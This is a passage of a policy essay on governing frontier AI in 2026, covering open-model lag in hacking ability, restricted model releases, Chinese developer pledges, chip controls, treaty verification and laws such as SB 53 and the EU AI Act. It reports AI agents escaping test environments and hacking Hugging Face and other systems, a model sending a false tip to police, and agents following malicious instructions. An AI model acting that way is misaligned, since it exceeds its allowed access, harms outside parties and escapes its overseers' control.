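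Estimating a model's hacking ability from its general ability can produce large errors. Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, only 95 days behind in general ability. But Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on hacking in a joint British and American assessment the same month, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Such estimates can also be too low, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

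When a test is so easy that every good model scores above 90%, it can no longer show which is better. Models may also have seen public test questions during training. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. That comparison may be out of date, but it is a good reason to distrust a short lag measured only on public tests.

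The public figures are least useful for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it measured the model's willingness to help, not its ability. High scores on science questions don't establish that ability either, for the reasons Karnofsky gave. A government can't use any of the lags in the table to estimate how long it has before a downloadable model could coach someone through making a pathogen.

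### What withholding buys

Suppose a company builds a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and gives it only to defenders, who need five months to repair what it finds. If outsiders get an equally good model after seven months, the defenders will have finished two months earlier. If outsiders get one after only three months, attackers can exploit the remaining flaws for two months.

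Even a three-month head start, which is too short to repair every flaw, cuts the attackers' time from five months to two. Exposure falls by more than that, because defenders repair flaws throughout the period. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and defenders repair 2,000 a month. With no head start, a flaw stays open to attack for 2.5 months on average, which makes 25,000 flaw-months of exposure. With a three-month head start, only 4,000 flaws remain when the attackers catch up, and they stay open for one more month on average, which makes 4,000 flaw-months, or 16% of the original exposure.

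| Head start | When repairs finish | Exposure, compared with no head start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months after attackers catch up | 100% |
| 2 weeks | 4½ months after | 81% |
| 3 months | 2 months after | 16% |
| 7 months | 2 months before | None |

Z.ai's two-week delay would remove about a fifth of the exposure in this example. The calculation assumes that attackers can do nothing until they have an equally capable model and that every flaw is equally dangerous. Defenders who fix the worst flaws first would do better than the table shows.

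### When others caught up with Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model and $100 million in usage credits to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to 40 other organisations, according to Just Security. By late September they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

OpenAI, another American signatory, was the first to catch up. In April the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cited reports that the company was about six months behind, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that same month. O'Reilly (2026) contrasted the model's general availability with Anthropic's restrictions and noted that some people were calling it "Mythos-like hacking, open to all", a phrase that exaggerated the similarity. CAISI tested both models with the outer layers of their safeguards switched off and found GPT-5.5 about as good as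 Mythos at hacking puzzles but clearly weaker at building exploits, scoring 41% to Mythos's 57% on ExploitBench. Customers also got GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, and OpenAI could monitor how they used it.

Sources disagree on when attackers got a comparable model without such controls. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in June, ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement, that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but CAISI's results show that it was still far behind at exploiting them. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 had roughly closed that gap by the time its weights were released in late August, just under five months after the announcement. Barry's index rates GLM-5.3 lower, at about the level of the best closed models before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 was still behind the leading models. The model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios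 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Based on AISI's comparison, the latest plausible date is 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for anyone to download. It performed about as well on the simulated networks as Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. The restricted release therefore gave defenders a head start of between just under five months and just under seven. If repairs took five months, defenders would have been exposed for a week or two with the shorter head start and finished almost two months early with the longer one.

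Nobody has published how long the repairs took, and Anthropic's figure counts flaws found, not flaws repaired. A repair also protects only the people who install it, and a published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Large companies that update within days probably gained much more from Project Glasswing than hospitals that update once a quarter.

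Saxe objects that once attackers can download a model close to the frontier, restricting access to the best closed model hurts the defenders who are denied it. For example, Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails prevented leading American models from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, calls this overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

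Saxe's point is a good argument for giving more defenders access and for ending a restriction once open models catch up. It is a weaker argument against restricting Mythos Preview in April, when no downloadable model came close to matching it.

It is also unclear how much harm the delay prevented. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to the model. Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. Epoch AI records a similar argument about GPT-5.5, whose launch caused no catastrophe. Perhaps the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, or perhaps defenders had already repaired the flaws that mattered most. Attackers who run a model on their own machines also leave little evidence of which model they used, so a month without a traced attack is weaker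 evidence about GLM-5.3 than it would be about a hosted service.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that withholding a model delays adversaries but does not stop them. Anthropic's restraint left Z.ai and Moonshot free to continue, as people who make the competition argument point out. But that restraint, like a review before release, reduced the United States' lead only slightly, and defenders had most of half a year to use the model.

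Withholding a model helps more in software than it would in biology, because the same model that finds a software flaw can help to fix it. Defenders can't patch the human body, and vaccines, stockpiles and checks on orders for synthetic DNA can take years to put in place. If outsiders also lagged by about half a year in biology, they would catch up with a withheld model long before governments were ready.

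## Whether anything restrains rival states and their companies

The Chinese developer Moonshot, China's Ministry of State Security and a ransomware gang are all outside the American accord, but they face different pressures. Moonshot has customers, investors and a regulator. The ministry answers to a government that wants results. The gang mainly risks arrest by local police, who may not be pursuing it.

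| Possible restraint | Chinese developers | Chinese army and intelligence services | Criminal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | Registration, ethics reviews, export rules | Little that outsiders can see | Strict on paper, patchy in practice |
| Self-interest | Foreign customers and reputation | Fear of losing control or starting a war | Fear of attracting too much attention |
| Denial of inputs | Chip controls | Chip controls, for large projects | Withheld models, until an open one catches up |
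| Deterrence | Trade blacklists | Retaliation | Arrests and seized servers |
| Agreement | Industry pledges | Agreements between states | None |

### Rules for Chinese developers

Chinese developers are subject to more national law on AI than American ones. Under the Interim Measures of July 2023, anyone who offers the public a chatbot or an image generator must register it with the government. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counted 238 registrations in 2024 and 302 in total since the rules came in. It compared the process to a licensing regime, which the American executive order disclaims.

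But the tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A developer could presumably register a model that avoids banned political topics without anyone checking whether it can hack into a bank.

Newer Chinese rules come closer to addressing the dangers covered by the Western commitments. In April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other institutions required companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

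On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies could not export, or could export only under restrictions. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws.

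It is unclear how such a rule would apply to a general-purpose model that finds flaws because it is good at programming. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that anyone could already download Z.ai's model, and Concordia AI did not expect the rules to end open-weight releases. The draft also covers only exports. It gives special protection to AI agents that serve China's defence and core government work by banning the export of their core technology.

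### The Chinese industry pledge

Chinese companies have made promises of their own. In December 2024 seventeen of them signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They agreed to:

- set up safety teams and name a leader responsible for them;
- have experts attack their models before each release or update;
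- protect their training data and users' data;
- monitor and test the security of their infrastructure;
- disclose what their models can do and where they fail;
- research the risks of newer systems such as agents, including "uncontrollable elements".

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that some passages in the Chinese commitments matched the Seoul commitments word for word. The main omission was Seoul's if-then structure, which requires signatories to set thresholds and stop if they can't stay below them. Chinese signatories promise only to define "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese text also doesn't mention biological weapons or hacking by the model itself. It does call for safety measures suited to open-source releases, which the Seoul text hardly addresses.

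Singer also thought the Chinese pledge might carry more weight at home than a Western one would. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs may therefore expect its regulator to remember the pledge. The White House task force puts similar pressure on American laboratories, but the Chinese system has a longer record of turning such pressure into law.

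The evidence on compliance is limited. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. China's national AI safety association, launched that February, had no dedicated staff or budget. The most substantial work came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework using software written by Britain's AI Security Institute.

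*Red Lines*, an American assessment of seven leading Chinese developers, found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. But the American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, along with DeepSeek, in the Future of Life Institute's July grades.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

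The best evidence that a Chinese developer will restrain itself comes from Moonshot, which did not sign the Seoul text and was not an original signatory of the Chinese one. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro to its own customers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The model is the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

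*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

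To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. It tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and succeeded if it made the program run code of its choosing within three attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
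|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) are all Moonshot's own. The new training had added 57 points to Kimi K3's score, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. A model that learns to program well apparently learns most of what it needs to hack.

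The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that overstates the protection because an attacker can try again. If every task were equally hard, these scores would mean that the released model succeeds on about 42% of single attempts and the uncut one on about 54%. An attacker would then need an average of 2.4 attempts with the released model instead of 1.8 with the uncut one, and each attempt takes little effort.

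Moonshot said it wanted to keep its published weights from advancing "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. The company also said the model was still behind closed models that had been on sale for at least three months. Moonshot probably met its aim, since AISI later found the model about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. The cuts also moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it.

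This is a relative standard, though, so the level it permits rises whenever an American company releases something stronger. If a closed model could one day shut down a power grid, the rule would allow an open model with the same ability a few months later. The rule covers only hacking, and Moonshot can drop it without breaking a promise.

Still, Moonshot gave up some performance on a product it sells, and it published a comparison that shows how little the measure achieved. None of the Western commitments requires such a comparison, and Maier suggests asking other developers for it. Moonshot did this without any American or European pledge, which counts against the idea that Chinese developers will take every advantage an American company gives up.

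Moonshot's motives are harder to judge. The draft export rules appeared only a week before the launch, so they probably came too late to shape the training. But the White House had been accusing the company since July of using banned chips. Moonshot could also lose American customers if investigators traced a serious attack to Kimi. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) names Cursor, DoorDash and Thinking Machines among the American companies that had used Moonshot's earlier models.

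### What Beijing says about the danger

The Chinese government has started to talk about AI in terms that would have been surprising a year ago. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that experts led the discussion of frontier risks at a major Chinese internet conference in November 2025, and that political leaders showed little sign of interest.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, ran an essay called "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. On 3 November China's economic planning agency had said the country would speed up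 AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from design to retirement.

The essay is not a policy, and the planning agency has not published a bill. But the statements weaken one argument for racing, that Chinese leaders don't believe in the danger and so have no reason to slow down. Chinese leaders may still race despite believing in the danger, as many American executives do.

Talks with Washington have moved slowly. By January 2025, Singer could point to only one agreement on frontier AI, in which President Biden and Xi Jinping accepted that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, and Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic about it, according to Concordia AI. Xi's visit in September added the channel for AI incidents, which could keep a country attacked by the other's runaway agents from mistaking an accident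 for an act of war.

### Spies, soldiers and criminals

No company pledge governs what an army or intelligence service does with AI, in China, the United States or anywhere else. President Trump signed the September accord, but its four layers of control apply to six companies, not to the Pentagon or the NSA. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers listed the industry's turn to military work among the emerging harms of 2026.

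Chinese law tends to help the state's agencies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Moonshot had to build the version that scored 90.5% to measure its cuts. An agency that wanted that version could ask for it, and outsiders could not know. The cuts therefore restrain people who download the model more than they restrain the Chinese state.

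Fear of the consequences could restrain those agencies. Their own networks run much of the same software as everyone else's, so an attack that spreads by itself may reach them too. Retaliation is a weaker threat in hacking than in nuclear war, because the victim may take months to work out who was responsible.

Agreements on hacking have a mixed record. In September 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security firm FireEye recorded fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, but the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

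Criminal groups do not sign voluntary commitments and already break the law, but police pressure still affects some of them. In May 2021 a ransomware group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, and caused shortages. The group wrote that it wanted to make money, not create problems for society. Days later it announced that it had lost control of its servers and was closing. American investigators recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom, but other gangs continued their attacks.

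Developers' choices probably do more to restrain criminals than anything a government says to them, since most gangs depend on models that others sell or publish. Even a published model can be too large for a gang to run on its own machines. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters, and a gang would probably have to rent servers to run it.

### Chip controls

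Export controls on chips do not require China's consent. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It relaxed them in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. It capped those sales at half of what Nvidia sells to American customers. Newer chips such as the GB300 remained restricted.

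Some chips get past export controls. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot in July of having access to Nvidia GB300 chips. That is an allegation, but prosecutors have documented large-scale smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. For comparison, xAI's cluster, one of the largest of 2024, opened with about 100,000 chips.

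The controls nevertheless hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", and that this had forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole industry adapting to the chip shortage.

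A hypothetical example shows how such workarounds add up. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability every eight months. A laboratory with a quarter of its rival's computing power then reaches each level 16 months after the rival. If smuggling doubles its supply, the delay falls to eight months. If scarcity also leads it to develop methods twice as efficient as the rival's, the delay disappears.

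The measured lag of about half a year suggests that Chinese developers have worked around much of the chip shortage, partly by learning from American models. Nobody knows how short the lag would be if they could buy chips freely, so it doesn't show that the controls failed. The controls may also matter more for using models than for training them, since a government needs far more chips to run a million copies of an agent at once than to train one good model.

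The controls are limited as a safety measure because they slow a developer down without making it more careful. A laboratory short of chips may well cut back on safety testing first. The controls also do almost nothing about a gang that needs only a few rented servers.

### A treaty that nobody could check

Agreements between states have failed before for lack of verification, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the worst example. The treaty, opened for signature in 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it and was one of the three states that kept its official text. Soon after signing, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug maker. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

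The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

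McBride and Thierer would expect the same of an AI treaty, and parts of the comparison support them. AI equipment, like a vaccine plant, can serve permitted or forbidden purposes, and a visitor may not be able to tell which. A state could hide a model behind a civilian company, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program behind Biopreparat. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but neither that restraint nor the danger to Soviet citizens persuaded Moscow to do the same. Fear of runaway AI may therefore not be enough to restrain states either.

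The comparison is weaker for training. A few rooms and some fermenters can produce a dangerous quantity of anthrax, but a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Satellites can see the buildings, and inspectors could count the chips. McBride and Thierer had already argued in January 2025 that the cost of training advanced systems was falling fast. That is true for any fixed level of ability, but the best models of 2026 still need enormous clusters. Inspectors might therefore be able to find the next frontier model while it is being trained, but not a copy of last year's.

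They also argued that governments would never get the access they needed, because companies had refused to let the first AI safety institutes test models early. By 2026 the leading American companies were giving the US government early access. It would be much harder for them to show the same models to Chinese inspectors, but inspectors may not need the models for everything. They could count a project's chips to learn how large it is without seeing its code.

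AI also differs from anthrax in that companies sell it, whereas the Soviet programme made nothing for sale. Outsiders test a new commercial model within days of its release, which makes concealment unattractive for companies. This testing does not cover models that a state builds for its own use.

### Proposals for agreement between states

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would go beyond company promises. On 22 September, the Dutch government published a call from the leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), it asks that companies be required to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them. It also asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards,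 "verify compliance" and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

The other is the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to negotiate when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham warned on 30 November that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

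| Proposal | Are the US and China involved? | Checks on companies | Checks on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call by 21 countries and the Commission | No | Mandatory tests before release, with outside experts | A possible body to verify compliance |
| Manchester Compact | Both belong to the G20; neither has agreed | Independent safety checks | None announced |
| US-China incident channel | Yes | None | None |

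The 21 countries proposed considering verification, which the biological weapons treaty lacked. Their weakness is that the United States and China did not sign, nor did Britain, France, Japan or India. Even if Germany, Canada and the other signatories could verify one another's compliance perfectly, they would learn nothing about the models that worry them most.

Britain has chosen a forum with the right members, but the text so far lacks that kind of check. Its independent safety checks would probably catch a careless company, but an evaluator can examine only the models it receives. A state could withhold others, much as the Soviet Union could have shown visitors its real vaccine plants while hiding its biological weapons work.

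Any clause on inspecting states would make the Compact harder for Burnham to sell in Washington and Beijing. The plan already faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable, according to Politico's account as summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). A modest first version might ask governments only to declare their largest computing clusters, since other states could compare the declarations with satellite pictures and chip sales. That would not reveal what a cluster was training, but a false declaration would give other states grounds for questions. Western governments had few such grounds in the Soviet case until people began to die in Sverdlovsk.

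Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks fail, Britain will have spent a year waiting for other countries before imposing legal requirements on companies in its own jurisdiction.

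## What binding law adds and whom it still misses

While Britain waits for the G20, California and the European Union already have laws on frontier models in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws penalize companies for not doing things that companies had previously promised voluntarily, such as publishing a safety framework. They also apply to companies that promised nothing, as long as they fit the legal definitions and a court or regulator can reach their money or customers.

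### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or has started to. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. For them the law works as follows:

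1. The developer publishes a safety framework. This explains how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also cover safeguards, the security of the weights and the use of models inside the company.
2. The developer follows the framework. It may rewrite it, but within 30 days of a significant change it must publish the new version and its reasons.
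3. With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
4. After a "critical safety incident", the developer has 15 days to tell the state. The deadline shrinks to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.
5. If the developer breaks one of these duties, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a company's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations.

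Under California's SB 53, a company that ignores its own safety framework now risks a lawsuit, not just the embarrassment it risked in 2024. The law also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers. But the state does not set the thresholds in the frameworks. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, summarized the requirements to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and do not violate it.

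The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing even that test in February 2026. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour by such models. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but announced no case. A court could probably settle what the wording meant, but SB 53 holds companies to rules they write themselves, so if they write them vaguely, their legal duty is equally vague.

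In September, the group also accused OpenAI of breaking its commitment to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, because it had not done so for its new Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This would be easier to prove, because it depends on whether the documents exist. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known so far.

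The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in the duty to report incidents. As enacted, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their own developer to escape its controls, but the state would have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed.

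According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, the incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, which limits what outsiders can learn from them. The state must instead publish an annual summary without company names. The law firm ZwillGen notes that this duty begins only on 1 January 2027.

The fines are small for these companies. A developer with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. A fine of that size would not deter it from a release worth hundreds of millions, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more.

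Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but it is not yet in force. The Act resembles SB 53 and uses the same revenue threshold, though it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

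### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever they are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

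These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million, which is large enough to influence a decision about a release.

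A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

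Meta gains much less by refusing the Code than a company would by refusing the White House accord, because the Act binds Meta anyway. Meta must still prove by other means that it meets the same duties, and it can expect more questions from the Commission. Staying out therefore brings none of the advantage it brought in the two-developer game.

The Code is also more precise about incidents than the American promises. Signatories agree to send the Commission a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The 2023 promise to share information set no deadline.

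The first test of the Commission's powers may involve OpenAI and Anthropic. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December because both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

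The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers think the Act does not cover such testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company is still using for research or prototyping. On a plain reading, that definition also leaves out an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory.

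The Commission can respond that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the drafters had planned trials in mind, not escapes. It can also cite the Act's preamble, under which developers should manage systemic risks over a model's whole life. The exclusion is also much weaker for models already on sale, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been available to customers for months when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. But if the companies win the argument, the Act would not cover the stage at which the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

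### When ordinary law catches a broken promise

General consumer law also applies to AI companies. It forbids businesses to mislead their customers, so a false statement about safety can be illegal even if the company made it voluntarily. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, and courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so the total can be large for a product with millions of users.

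Investors who buy shares in a public offering can similarly sue over a material falsehood in the registration documents, without proving that the company meant to deceive. A safety promise that Anthropic repeated in its prospectus would therefore carry more legal weight than the same promise in a blog post. But judges tend to dismiss claims based on vague aspirations, and any damages would go to shareholders, not to the victims of an accident.

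Both kinds of law punish false statements, so a company can protect itself by promising less. A developer that never claims to test for dangerous capabilities can skip those tests without deceiving anyone. Laws against breaking into computers don't have this weakness, because they apply whatever the company has said.

The Hugging Face incident has led to lawsuits of both kinds. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking or using its data and introducing a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The plaintiffs want the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its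 AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

A California law in force since January 2026 bars a defendant that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not use its most obvious defence, that the agents did it. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

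The plaintiffs still face two problems. First, they have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and the company can say it never meant its agents to leave the test. The emails in which staff reportedly warned about security would help the plaintiffs, but knowing that an escape was possible doesn't prove the company knew one was under way. Second, the computer crime law gives the right to sue to the owner of the damaged system, and Hugging Face owned it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

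The state has a stronger position because it can sue on behalf of the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), the same day OpenAI's president signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. Bonta sued on 15 November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

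California's lawsuit against OpenAI claims both that the company made deceptive statements about safety and that it is a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI's promises matter to the deception claim, and more specific promises are easier to prove false. The nuisance claim concerns unreasonable harm to the public and would work equally well against a developer that had signed no voluntary commitments.

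Bonta could also draw on earlier promises. In October 2025, when OpenAI needed his approval to restructure, he negotiated concessions from the company, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The wording is as loose as anything in the White House accord, but OpenAI gave these assurances to an official who could sue the company.

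No ruling in either case is publicly known, and both may take years. In 2000, local governments in California sued makers of lead paint for creating a public nuisance, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. Frontier developers replace their models several times a year, so a judgment is likely to concern systems that nobody uses any more. The suits may do more good, and do it sooner, by forcing OpenAI to hand over documents that would show outsiders how the company made its decisions.

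### Two federal bills

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Anthropic circulated a rival draft privately, and Politico published it on 16 October. The two bills differ most over how the government could stop a dangerous model.

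| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
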